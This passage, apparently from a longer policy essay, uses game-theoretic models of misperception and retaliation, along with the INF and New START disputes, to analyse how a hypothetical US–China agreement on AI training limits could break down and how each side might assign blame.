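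Protection is a much weaker reason to leave an agreement on incident disclosure. If Washington reports an accident two weeks late, Beijing may have to take precautions late, but it will rarely suffer a lasting disadvantage. Roberts describes a similar distinction from the Cold War, when American officials had to separate Soviet cheating that mattered militarily from cheating that cast doubt on Soviet honesty but barely affected American security. The second kind might still be a reason to punish Moscow or trust it less, but it gave Washington little need for protection.

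### When the injured state wanted to leave anyway

All three arguments assume that China would rather have kept the agreement. If China had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it might already have wanted to withdraw, and the American breach would give it a respectable excuse.

A threat to retaliate can deter defection better when the state making it would benefit from carrying it out. The United States has more reason to fear retaliation that China would benefit from than retaliation that China would regret. But a government that benefits from punishing breaches also has a motive to look for them, and may allege some that never happened. If Washington expects to be accused whether or not it cheats, it has less reason to comply.

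A government's hidden wish to leave is harder to detect when it cites belief or protection as its reason. China could claim that it misreads restraint 5 percent of the time when the true figure is 30 percent. That would make mistrust of 0.45 appear to be 0.83, and a weak case for withdrawal would look strong. China could also exaggerate how far a single training run would set it back. Outsiders would struggle to check either claim without access to Chinese intelligence.

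They also can't settle the matter by asking whether other countries believe the accuser. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many friends and allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the so-called Yellow Rain allegations. Many of them concluded that America could not be trusted to get its evidence right. But Roberts points out that governments may also find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

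The way a state withdraws is evidence of its motives, though not conclusive evidence. If China says it is leaving because it fears falling behind in training, that fear doesn't explain why it would also stop reporting accidents. If it says it has lost trust in the United States but can't name any evidence that would restore that trust, there is reason to suspect that it wanted to leave. However, a sincere government might do the same out of anger, or because it has good reason to think that nothing the United States could offer would reassure it.

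### Choosing an exit and the terms of return

A government that withdraws to punish should announce the penalty before any breach, make it large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and say when it will end. For example, China could declare that it will ignore the training ceiling for two rounds and then comply again if the United States does. China can return even if its opinion of the United States hasn't improved, because the threat of another penalty can still deter cheating. Ending the penalty early would weaken the next threat.

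If China has withdrawn because its beliefs changed, a fixed date for returning makes little sense, since China would learn nothing about American intentions by waiting two years. It needs new evidence, and American promises are poor evidence because a government planning to cheat would make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure other states at the end of the Cold War. China might therefore ask the United States to do something that a government planning to cheat would be unwilling to do. China should also return if it learns that it misread the original evidence, without asking the United States to make amends for a breach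 that never happened.

If China withdraws to protect itself, it should drop only the commitments that leave it exposed. If the training ceiling does so, China should drop that and keep its promises on incident disclosure and human control of weapons. The Vienna Convention allows the victim of a material breach to suspend a treaty in part or in whole. Renewed American compliance might not be enough to bring China back, since the United States would still have the model it trained in secret. China would want the United States to give up that advantage or allow it time to catch up, and would then want inspections quick enough to catch another breach before it did lasting harm. With those in place, China could return even if it still mistrusted the United States.

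Suspension is usually easier to reverse than full exit, whatever the reason for leaving. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over terms and then enforce them. Expecting a long relationship makes enforcement easier, because each state has more to lose from retaliation. But it also gives each state a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer. A suspension leaves the old terms in place, so the two governments need only settle whether the conditions for return have been met. After a full exit, they may have to bargain over the ceiling again while both train larger models. China might accept that delay if the breach had revealed a flaw in the agreement, such as inspections too slow to catch a secret training run, because it would then need new terms anyway.

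## How one misread act becomes a lasting cycle

Two states can fall into a cycle of retaliation even if neither cheats. Suppose the United States and China both keep to a limit on AI training and play tit-for-tat, choosing their moves at the same time in each round. In round 2 the United States complies, but Chinese analysts mistake a burst of activity at an American data center for a forbidden training run. Neither side makes another mistake.

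### Tit-for-tat after one error

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the rounds go like this:

| Round | United States | China | US payoff | Chinese payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Restraint, which China sees as defection | Restraint | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Restraint | Defection | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defection | Restraint | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Restraint | Defection | 0 | 5 |
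| 6 | Defection | Restraint | 5 | 0 |

China defects in round 3 to punish a breach that never happened. The United States holds back in that round because it saw China hold back in round 2. In round 4, the United States copies China's defection, while China copies the American restraint it saw in round 3. The two sides keep taking turns punishing each other, each able to say it only copied what it saw the other do, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

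The pattern is worse if the states move in turns. Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that one error between two tit-for-tat players then leads to steady mutual punishment, because each player keeps copying the other's last defection. Each side gets a payoff of 1 per round. Governments often announce chip and mineral controls in reply to one another, so the turn-taking model may be the better guide to trade measures.

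Further errors make the simultaneous version less regular. Suppose each side misreads 5 percent of the other's moves, whether restraint or defection. If one side shows restraint with probability *p* in this round, the other will show restraint in the next with probability 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above one half. If both sides are certain to show restraint at first, the probability falls to 0.95 after one round, 0.905 after two and 0.67 after ten. In the long run it settles at one half, and a lower error rate slows the fall without changing that limit.

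If the states only ever mistake restraint for defection, restraint eventually dies out, because two tit-for-tat players who are both defecting can escape that pattern only if one of them mistakes a defection for restraint.

Strategies that forgive some defections can break the pattern. A more basic weakness of tit-for-tat is that its players never consider why the other side defected. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study players who do, and find that the outcome depends on who knows about the original mistake.

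### When both sides know about the mistake

In the repeated game, two states swap the roles of leader and follower each round. The follower sees the leader's move before choosing its own, but it sometimes mistakes restraint for defection. It never mistakes defection for restraint. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier assurance game.

A leader that defects can expect defection in return, which is worth 0. A leader that shows restraint gets 1 if the follower is a normal type and reads the move correctly. Otherwise it gets −0.5, assuming that the follower answers an apparent defection with a real one. If *m* is the leader's mistrust and *e* is the misreading rate, the chance of success is (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*). Restraint is worth trying as long as

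*m* ≤ 1 − *l* / ((1 − *e*)(1 + *l*)),

where *l* is the loss from being restrained alone. With a loss of 0.5 and a misreading rate of 5 percent, the cutoff is about 0.65. For simultaneous moves it was only 0.5. A leader has less reason to defect, because the follower sees the defection in time to answer it.

Suppose both states are normal and start with mistrust of 0.2. The United States leads with restraint in round 1, and China misreads it. As in the earlier Bayes example, Chinese mistrust jumps to 0.83, so China defects in that round and again when it leads in round 2.

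Now suppose the misperception is public, meaning that the United States knows China misread its move. It then expects even a normal China to defect in round 2, so it learns nothing from the defection and its mistrust stays at 0.2. When it next leads, it shows restraint, which is worth 0.64 on average. There is a 95 percent chance that China reads the move correctly this time. In the model a bad type never shows restraint, so China would then know that the United States is normal and return to restraint itself. A second misreading would only delay this. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal states eventually reach lasting mutual restraint with probability 1.

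For this to work, the United States has to know what China believes it saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping countries recognize each other's misperceptions may be among the most important things international organizations do. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to open could help in the same way if each government used it to report its suspicions of the other as well as its own accidents.

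Such a report would still be weaker than the public signal in the model, which both sides see automatically. China might hesitate to describe its suspicions because that could reveal how it watches American data centers. A hostile China could also defect on purpose, claim it had misread an American move, and benefit from continued American restraint. The United States would have to judge whether to believe the claim, which is hard when trust is already low.

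### When only one side knows

A misperception is private if only the side that made it saw the signal. The first two rounds go as before, but the United States doesn't know that China misread its move. It sees only that it showed restraint in round 1 and that China defected in round 2.

The United States knows that China's apparent defection in round 2 may have an innocent explanation. Of 100 governments that look like China to the United States, 20 are bad types, and all of them defect. Of the 80 normal ones, 4 misread the American move in round 1 and now defect in response. The other 76 show restraint, but the United States misreads 5 percent of them, or 3.8. So 20 of the 27.8 apparent defectors are bad types, and American mistrust rises to 0.72. That is lower than China's 0.83, because there have been two chances for an honest mistake instead of one, but still above the cutoff of 0.65,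 so the United States defects when it leads in round 3.

China learns nothing from this, because it expects both a normal and a bad United States to defect after seeing a defection. Its mistrust stays at 0.83, and it defects in round 4. The United States learns nothing from that either. Both normal states then defect in every round, and no move gives either a reason to change its mind.

The United States considers that China might be responding to something it misread, but it can't tell such a response from an unprovoked defection, which it thinks is more likely. If it could see China's misreading, its mistrust would be 0.2 and it would show restraint again.

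The two states fall into this trap only if their intelligence is fairly good. With these payoffs and starting beliefs, each must misread less than about 7 percent of the other's restraint. At 10 percent, American mistrust after round 2 would be 0.57, below the 0.63 cutoff for that error rate, so the United States would lead with restraint again and China would get another chance to read it correctly.

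The mistake must also come in the first round. If China reads the first American move correctly, it knows for good that the United States is normal, and it keeps leading with restraint even if the United States later misreads a Chinese move. At a 5 percent misreading rate, two normal states therefore fall into the permanent trap one time in twenty. If real relationships are at all similar, the first few rounds of a new AI limit deserve the most care, because neither side has a record yet to weigh against an alarming report.

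People in long conflicts often describe a similar pattern. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army: "We all have different starting points for evil." They also see this pattern in the dispute over Taiwan, where most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island was consistent with the status quo, while China viewed it as a significant escalation.

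The dispute over Taiwan is harder to resolve than the one in the model, though. The US and Chinese governments told each other publicly how they saw the status quo, and each accused the other of changing it. The dispute persisted because they disagreed about what the status quo was, not about what Pelosi had done. Better information about each other's perceptions would not settle a dispute like this.

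### Short memory

A permanent trap can't explain why most conflicts eventually end. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) offers an explanation based on forgetting. In its model, each side has new decision-makers every time it moves. They know the other side's last move toward them and how much time has passed, but not when the conflict began or who started it.

A normal official who inherits a conflict has to ask how likely it is that a mistake caused it. Since one misreading is enough to keep both sides defecting, the answer depends on how many chances for a misreading there have been. If *m*₀ is the starting mistrust, then mistrust after *t* chances is

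*m*₀ / (*m*₀ + (1 − *m*₀)(1 − (1 − *e*)^*t*)).

The term (1 − *e*)^*t* is the probability that normal states have got through all *t* chances without a misreading. With starting mistrust of 0.2 and a misreading rate of 5 percent, the first three values are:

| Chances for error | Normal states in conflict, out of 80 | Bad types, out of 20 | Mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 20 | 0.72 |
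| 3 | 11.4 | 20 | 0.64 |

After one or two chances, mistrust is still above the cutoff of 0.65, and the official continues the conflict. After three, mistrust is just below the cutoff, so the official tries restraint even though the other side's last move looked like defection. If the other side is normal and reads the move correctly, both return to restraint until the next misreading.

The count then starts again. Everyone knows that a normal state would have tried restraint at that point, so an apparent defection right after it is again strong evidence of a bad type. Normal states therefore retry restraint every three periods, which makes the end of a conflict predictable even though its start is random.

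The longer two states have had to fall into conflict by mistake, the less an observer can infer about either of them from the conflict. After very many chances, almost every pair of normal states would be in conflict too, so mistrust would fall back to its starting value of 0.2. In this model, permanent conflict would therefore not be evidence of hostility, though an official might take it as proof.

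### Why rarer mistakes make longer conflicts

If the misreading rate falls to 2 percent, the cutoff becomes 0.66 and one apparent defection raises mistrust to 0.93. Mistrust is still 0.69 after six chances for error and drops below the cutoff only after the seventh, so normal states retry restraint every seven periods instead of every three. When mistakes are rare, an apparent defection is stronger evidence against the other state, and more time must pass before a mistake becomes a believable explanation.

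The same formulas give the share of periods in which two normal states see each other defect:

| Misreading rate | Periods between retries | Share of periods in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 4% | 4 | 9.6% |
| 2% | 7 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 14 | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 134 | 6.5% |

Cutting the mistake rate from 5 to 4 percent barely reduces time in conflict, because conflicts become less frequent but last longer. Cutting it from 5 to 0.1 percent reduces that time by only a third. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the share of time spent in conflict never falls to zero as mistakes become rare, as long as starting mistrust stays the same. With these numbers, it levels off at about 6.4 percent.

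Lower mistrust shortens the cycles. At a misreading rate of 2 percent, cutting starting mistrust from 0.2 to 0.05 leads normal states to retry restraint every other period and spend only 3 percent of periods in conflict. By contrast, at a misreading rate of 5 percent and starting mistrust of 0.4, they wait nine periods before each retry and spend 22 percent of periods in conflict. Better satellites would therefore help much more if something else also made the two governments less suspicious of each other.

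The strict schedule comes from assuming that officials can count the periods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study officials who do not know how long the relationship has lasted. After an apparent defection, these officials retry restraint at random, with a probability of about 34 percent if the misreading rate is 5 percent and 14 percent if it is 2 percent. Conflicts still end, and they last longer when misreadings are rarer. The same is broadly true of officials who remember several recent moves, or who never forget a few old grievances, although their retries need not come at regular intervals.

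In these models, remembering how a conflict started can help end it or prolong it. An official who discovered that the conflict began when the other side misread his own government would restore restraint at once. One who feels sure the other side started it tends to fight on, while one who is unsure is more willing to try peace. Short memory probably describes Washington, where a new administration can replace most senior officials, better than Beijing, where Xi has led since 2012. But even governments with good archives can disagree about when a conflict started.

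Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the cycles with Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After four decades of relative peace, the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948. Conservatives took the unrest that followed in Bogotá for a Liberal move against them, and civil war resumed. That war ended in 1957 with a power-sharing agreement that hard-liners helped negotiate.

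The pattern fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Conservatives had feared that growing Liberal popularity would shut them out of power permanently, and that fear about the future balance of power could have led to fighting without any misreading. The 1957 agreement also changed what each party stood to lose by keeping the peace. In the account by the political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky draw on, the leaders learned from their horror at the violence, which is different from concluding that the violence was weak evidence about their opponents. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that showing the mechanism at work would take serious empirical research.

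### What the results depend on

The trap is permanent largely because the players are short-sighted. In round 3 of the private case, American mistrust is 0.72, so restraint has a 27 percent chance of working and an expected loss of 0.10 in that round. But if it worked, the United States would gain about 1 in every later round. By this rough calculation, a government with a discount factor above 0.3 would take the gamble, and few governments are impatient enough to refuse it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky chose short-sighted players to rule out this kind of experiment, and they accept that a more forward-looking leader could break a trap.

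Patience could also cause trouble that the model leaves out. A hostile government that cared about the future might show restraint for several rounds, then defect when it mattered most. If so, one act of restraint would no longer prove good intentions.

The assumption that a state's type is fixed matters most in the public case, where lasting restraint depends on each state becoming permanently certain that the other is normal. After an election or a change of leadership, a state may have to prove again that it is normal, and a new misreading can then do as much harm as the first.

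The assumption that states never mistake defection for restraint has a similar effect, since it makes every observation of restraint conclusive. For limits on AI training, it is probably the least realistic assumption of all, because a secret run may leave nothing visible to satellites. If China detected only half of all defections, an apparent act of American restraint would lower its mistrust from 0.2 to 0.12 rather than to zero. By contrast, Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that the short-memory cycles remain essentially unchanged when players can also mistake bad actions for good ones.

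But errors in both directions don't guarantee an escape when memory is long. In 2013, the economists Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti built a model with such errors, where one side is unsure about the other and information accumulates over time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that the unsure side's belief must eventually settle, and that it can settle at a level where that side expects war from a normal opponent as well as from a bad one. That side then learns nothing from further fighting and has no reason to change course, so the two remain in a permanent "war trap". In other cases they reach permanent peace. The short-memory model never settles in either state, because each new set of officials loses what the last one learned.

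All of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results also require an assurance game. If each round were a prisoner's dilemma, their short-sighted players would defect every time, and clearer information about past mistakes would not help. The models therefore fit incident disclosure better than the pace of frontier development.

### Do most spirals begin with a mistake?

Kydd argues that most mistrust between states is warranted because at least one of them really is hostile. In a model from his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, each state receives an imperfect report about the other's type and then plays a single round. Two normal states can end up in a "tragic" spiral if the reports mislead them, but Kydd concludes, in a passage quoted by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, that such cases are likely to be "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". He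 interprets the origins of the Cold War the same way, with a security-seeking United States facing a Soviet Union that was probably expansionist.

The numbers above show why this is plausible. Suppose mistrust of 0.2 is accurate, meaning that one government in five is a bad type. Among 100 pairs of states, 64 consist of two normal ones and 36 include at least one bad type. In a single round with a leader, a follower and a 5 percent misreading rate, about 3 of the 64 normal pairs end up in conflict, along with all 36 of the others. Misreadings therefore account for about 8 percent of the conflicts, or less than 2 percent if the misreading rate is 1 percent.

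Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this reasoning fails once conflicts can last. With short memory, normal pairs spend 9.7 percent of their time in conflict at the 5 percent misreading rate, which raises the share of conflicts that are tragic to about 15 percent. As misreading becomes very rare, the share levels off near 10 percent, whereas Kydd expected it to vanish. Tragic conflicts are still a small minority in this example. The reply also doesn't apply to states with full memory, because their permanent trap begins only with a misreading in the first round and so becomes rare as information improves.

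A stronger objection is that states act on their mistrust even when it is inaccurate. Suppose each state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its opponent is bad, when only one government in twenty is. If states also have short memories and misread 5 percent of actions, about two thirds of all conflict would be between normal states. Kydd's conclusion depends on governments being roughly right about each other.

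It is hard to tell whether Washington and Beijing are normal or hostile states. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) relates its argument to that of the historian Herbert Butterfield, who thought that no leader could ever know what was in another leader's mind. The record of a long conflict helps little, because both normal and hostile states defect once it is under way. The way the conflict began is the most informative evidence, but it is also what the two sides are most likely to dispute.

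## How the first defector can call the withdrawal bad faith

Suppose the American government laboratory that appeared to use three times the permitted computing power really did so, and China suspended the training ceiling in response. Washington could then accuse China of bad faith, claiming that it never meant to keep the agreement and had been waiting for an excuse to drop the ceiling. The United States and China already trade similar charges over chips and minerals. If other governments believe this one, they will treat China as the state that broke its word, and the United States may escape any penalty for the breach.

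### Three premises

The charge has three premises: the American training run was not a breach, the dispute began with China's withdrawal, and the withdrawal shows what China intended all along.

Washington could defend the first premise by denying that the run took place, arguing that the agreement allowed it, or blaming a contractor. Any of these could be true, but not all of them, since a run that never took place can't also have been within the rules. A government that moves from one defense to the next as evidence comes out becomes hard to believe.

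Washington can move the starting date without saying anything false. The sentence "China stopped observing the ceiling on 1 June" could be true and still leave out what happened in May. Listeners who hear of no earlier breach will tend to assume there wasn't one.

The claim about China's intentions is the weakest, because it doesn't follow even if the other two premises are true. China may have misread an innocent run and left sincerely, or signed in good faith and changed its mind later. Its record of compliance also counts in its favor. If a government that never meant to keep the ceiling had a one-in-five chance of breaking it each round, it would have only an 11 percent chance of complying for ten rounds. But a patient government waiting for a good pretext would also have a perfect record.

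Proof of the American breach doesn't show why China withdrew either, because China may have wanted to leave anyway. So the two governments could agree on every fact about the training run and still accuse each other of bad faith.

### Sincere misunderstanding

Sometimes the accuser sincerely believes the charge. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misunderstanding" to mean uncertainty about what an adversary has perceived or how much it currently trusts the other side. If China defected because it had privately mistaken US conduct for a breach, the defection would look unprovoked to the United States. The United States would be right that it had committed no breach but would misjudge China's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of the First World War, in which allegations of German atrocities contributed to escalation, although the German side did not understand the allegations' effect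 well.

American leaders could be just as sincere after a real breach. Laboratory staff might have falsified the logs and deceived their own government, or the two governments might have signed the same text with different ideas of which computing counted as training. American leaders might still reject evidence that should change a sincere accuser's mind, because it would come from China when they had just concluded that China was dishonest.

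### Self-serving perception

Two governments can also know about the same acts and each weigh its own more lightly. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) found a physical version of this in six pairs of people. In each pair, a motor first pressed on one person's left index finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two people then took turns pressing on each other's finger and were told to match the force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 percent on each turn and had grown more than tenfold after eight turns.

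To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people individually. Each felt a steady force on one finger and tried to reproduce it. They consistently pressed too hard when they used the other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control a motor that pressed for them. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and tones them down, so that a self-made force feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. On this account, two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be reporting what they felt.

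In a 2006 essay quoted in Althouse (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued more broadly that people feel their own reasons and pains more vividly than those of others, and so come to see their own blows as justified responses. Graded retaliation between states could escalate in the same way. If each government underestimated the weight of its own new controls by a quarter while trying to match the other's, each round would be a third heavier than the last. After five rounds, the controls would be more than four times as heavy as at the start.

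The finger results are weak evidence about how foreign ministries behave, though. A ministry has no nervous system to make its own export controls feel weaker than they are, and its staff have months to compare assessments. The political scientist Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that findings from psychology apply to organizations "only with great care". He also objected that writers on conflict spirals had assumed, with little evidence, that fear caused Soviet aggression.

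Experiments on how people judge an opponent's proposals are closer to diplomacy. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. In the best-known experiment, from the 1980s, researchers asked Americans about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Of those who believed President Reagan had proposed it, 90 percent considered it even-handed or favorable to the United States, compared with 44 percent of those who believed it came from Gorbachev.

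Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran similar tests during a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. In another study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also considered a proposal from a dovish Israeli government bad for their own people, so the "other side" can be a rival party at home.

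These results suggest that China would struggle to clear itself by offering fair terms for its return to the ceiling. Americans might find the terms suspicious because China had proposed them. That suspicion is sometimes justified. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that an opponent's support for a proposal is reasonable evidence when people are unsure what the proposal is worth. In the nuclear experiment, Americans who couldn't judge the details had some reason to wonder what Gorbachev knew. The suspicion becomes an error when people can check the terms but still judge them by who proposed them.

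A leader can also hold a view of the adversary that no behavior could change. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, on the premise that decision-makers act on their image of another state, which may be inaccurate. Holsti coded Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union and found that Dulles did not think better of the country when he saw it as less hostile, and tended to attribute its friendlier conduct to weakness. Scholars call this an "inherent bad faith" image.

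Such an image can keep a concession from changing an official's mind. Suppose an American official puts the chance that China is hostile at 0.8, and then China makes a concession. If he thinks a hostile China would make it a quarter of the time and a friendly China always would, his estimate should fall to 0.5. If he thinks a hostile China would also always make it, because it is weak, his estimate should stay at 0.8. Both estimates follow Bayes' rule, so any error is in his assumption about how a hostile state behaves, and that assumption could be right. A study of Dulles's statements can't show how common such images are, because he is only one man.

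### Blame aimed at allies and publics

A government that knows about its own breach can still accuse its rival of bad faith, because its main audience may be its allies or its own voters. If Washington accused Beijing, it might want allies to keep supporting its chip controls or voters to accept the cost of a faster race, and looking like the injured party would help with either.

The first defector's charge of bad faith can persuade a neutral observer who reasons correctly but saw only the withdrawal. Suppose the observer thinks China is equally likely to be an honest state, which leaves an agreement only after a real breach, or an opportunist, which also leaves when convenient. Suppose also that honest states leave 30 percent of the time and opportunists 60 percent. Among 100 states of each type, 30 honest ones and 60 opportunists would leave, so after seeing China leave, the observer should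 lower its estimate that China is honest from one half to one third.

Now suppose China proves that the United States had cheated first. To see how far this helps, assume that partners cheat 30 percent of the time, whichever type they are dealing with, and that every state leaves when its partner cheats:

| | Honest states, out of 100 | Opportunists, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave after a real breach | 30 | 30 |
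| Leave without a breach | 0 | 30 |
| Stay | 70 | 40 |

The proof rules out the 30 opportunists that left without a breach, leaving 30 honest states and 30 opportunists. The observer's belief that China is honest therefore returns to one half, where it stood on the day China signed. Even full proof of the breach can't raise it further, because an opportunist would have left after the breach too.

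Washington can weaken the observer's belief in China's honesty without proving that it complied. In this example, that belief is always half the probability the observer assigns to an American breach. China's exit alone makes the probability of a breach two thirds. If Washington can persuade the observer to lower it to two fifths, belief in China's honesty falls from one third to one fifth. A bare denial shouldn't achieve this, since guilty and innocent governments both issue denials, but a plausible technical excuse might, if checking it would take more expertise than the observer has.

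Withdrawal is also much easier to see than most breaches. China would announce its exit, but proving that the secret training run happened might require China to reveal how it spies on American laboratories. The Reagan administration had similar trouble when it failed to persuade allies of its Yellow Rain allegations. The example also assumes that honest states never misread anything. If China had left because of an honest mistake, the observer would take it for an opportunist.

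Outsiders often cannot tell deliberate blame from the sincere kinds, because the accusation is worded the same way. All of these kinds can exist within one government at once. The intelligence agency might know about the breach, the president might prefer not to ask, and the official who reads out the accusation might believe it.

### What the law can settle

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the victim's right to suspend or end a two-party treaty depends more on the importance of the violated provision than on the size of the violation. Even a small excess over the training ceiling might therefore qualify as a material breach, while a late report on a minor matter probably would not.

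The International Law Commission's articles require countermeasures to be proportionate and reversible, and permit them only to make the other state comply again. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

Under both sets of rules, a state's wish to leave doesn't settle whether its withdrawal is lawful. A government that already wanted to leave a treaty may still lawfully suspend it after a real material breach. The rules can therefore be used to test the claim that no breach came first, but not to show what the withdrawing state intended all along. In the two cases below, no court had authority to decide even whether a breach had come first, so each government decided for itself.

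### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which Washington later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Either test could have passed as lawful by itself, but together they indicated that the missile was banned.

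Moscow replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. It also said that American missile-defense launchers in Romania broke the treaty because they could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that some American target missiles and armed drones broke it too. Washington answered that the launchers lacked the equipment and software to fire cruise missiles.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On 4 December, his administration formally declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Russian President Vladimir Putin cited that order of events, saying the Americans had decided to leave and then looked for reasons. He has a point if the story begins in October 2018, but the United States had been complaining about Russian violations since 2014.

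The United States suspended the INF Treaty in February 2019 and left it in August. Washington needed a Russian breach to suspend the treaty immediately, but it could leave just by giving six months' notice and invoking the treaty's "extraordinary events" clause. The exit could therefore have been lawful even if Russia's 9M729 missile had complied with the treaty.

Washington was probably right that Russia had cheated. NATO endorsed the charge, and the Netherlands said its own intelligence confirmed it. But Washington might have left the treaty even if Russia had complied. Trump also named China, which the treaty did not bind, as a reason to build the banned missiles. Sixteen days after the exit, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometers, using a launcher from the family Moscow had complained about. The best reading may be that Russia cheated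 first and some American officials were glad to leave.

### The suspension of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and gave each the right to eighteen inspections a year. The two governments halted inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In June 2022 Washington declined to renew the pause, and in August it asked to inspect a Russian site. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) traces the dispute that followed, in which the two governments disagreed at every step:

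| Event | Washington's account | Moscow's account |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022: Russia closes all its sites to inspectors | A breach, because the treaty's exemption covers specific problems at specific sites | Permitted, because travel and visa restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States |
| November 2022: Russia postpones a meeting of the treaty's commission | A breach, because Russia did not hold it within 45 days | A result of bad relations that Washington had created |
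| February 2023: Russia suspends the treaty | Legally invalid, so Russia remains bound | A response to an American material breach and changed circumstances |

Each government said it was responding to the other. The Russian ministry accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the ministry complained that Ukraine, with obvious American help, had tried to strike the sites that Washington wanted to inspect. The ministry also said the United States had exceeded the treaty's numerical limits, a complaint about submarine launch tubes and bombers that the United States had converted so that they would no longer count. Deep Cuts' *New START's Uncertain Future* lists the conversions among the issues that Russia could have pursued if both sides had fully restored the treaty.

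Washington answered that Russia had not tried to use the rights it said it had lost. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) states that the United States had been ready to receive inspectors since June 2022, and that Russia had last given notice of an inspection on 25 February 2020. Moscow could reply that giving notice was pointless if its inspectors couldn't fly, but a request that Washington refused would have been much better evidence of an American breach.

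The numerical charges were harder to settle because both countries were close to the limits. In March 2023 the United States declared 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, exactly the number allowed. A single wrongly converted launcher would have put it over. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Only inspections, which had stopped, could have resolved differences that small.

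Russia's argument from changed circumstances looks weak. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the treaty, and the change must radically transform what the parties still have to do. Moscow addressed the first condition by saying that nobody would have signed New START without the principles in its preamble. It's hard to see how it met the second, since it promised to keep observing the numerical limits. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of an obligation to the other party. Much of the hostility Moscow described followed its invasion of Ukraine, which most UN members had condemned as a violation of the UN Charter.

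Russia also gave far less than the usual three months' notice. Putin announced the suspension on 21 February and signed it into law on 28 February, according to *Russia suspends participation* (2023).

The American countermeasures followed the legal tests closely. Washington notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It first withheld its twice-yearly data, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. In June 2023 it stopped most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and withheld telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. It kept to the treaty's central limits and continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The State Department described withholding telemetry as a countermeasure, but also argued that the treaty did not require the data unless the two sides had agreed which launches to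 cover. If so, withholding it broke no obligation and did not need to be justified as a countermeasure.

The visa dispute shows that which side seems at fault depends on when an observer starts watching. In August 2022, Moscow said that American restrictions were keeping its inspectors out, and Washington denied it. After June 2023, Washington did keep them out, and said it was responding to Russia's refusal to allow inspections. An observer who first paid attention that summer would have seen the United States blocking inspections.

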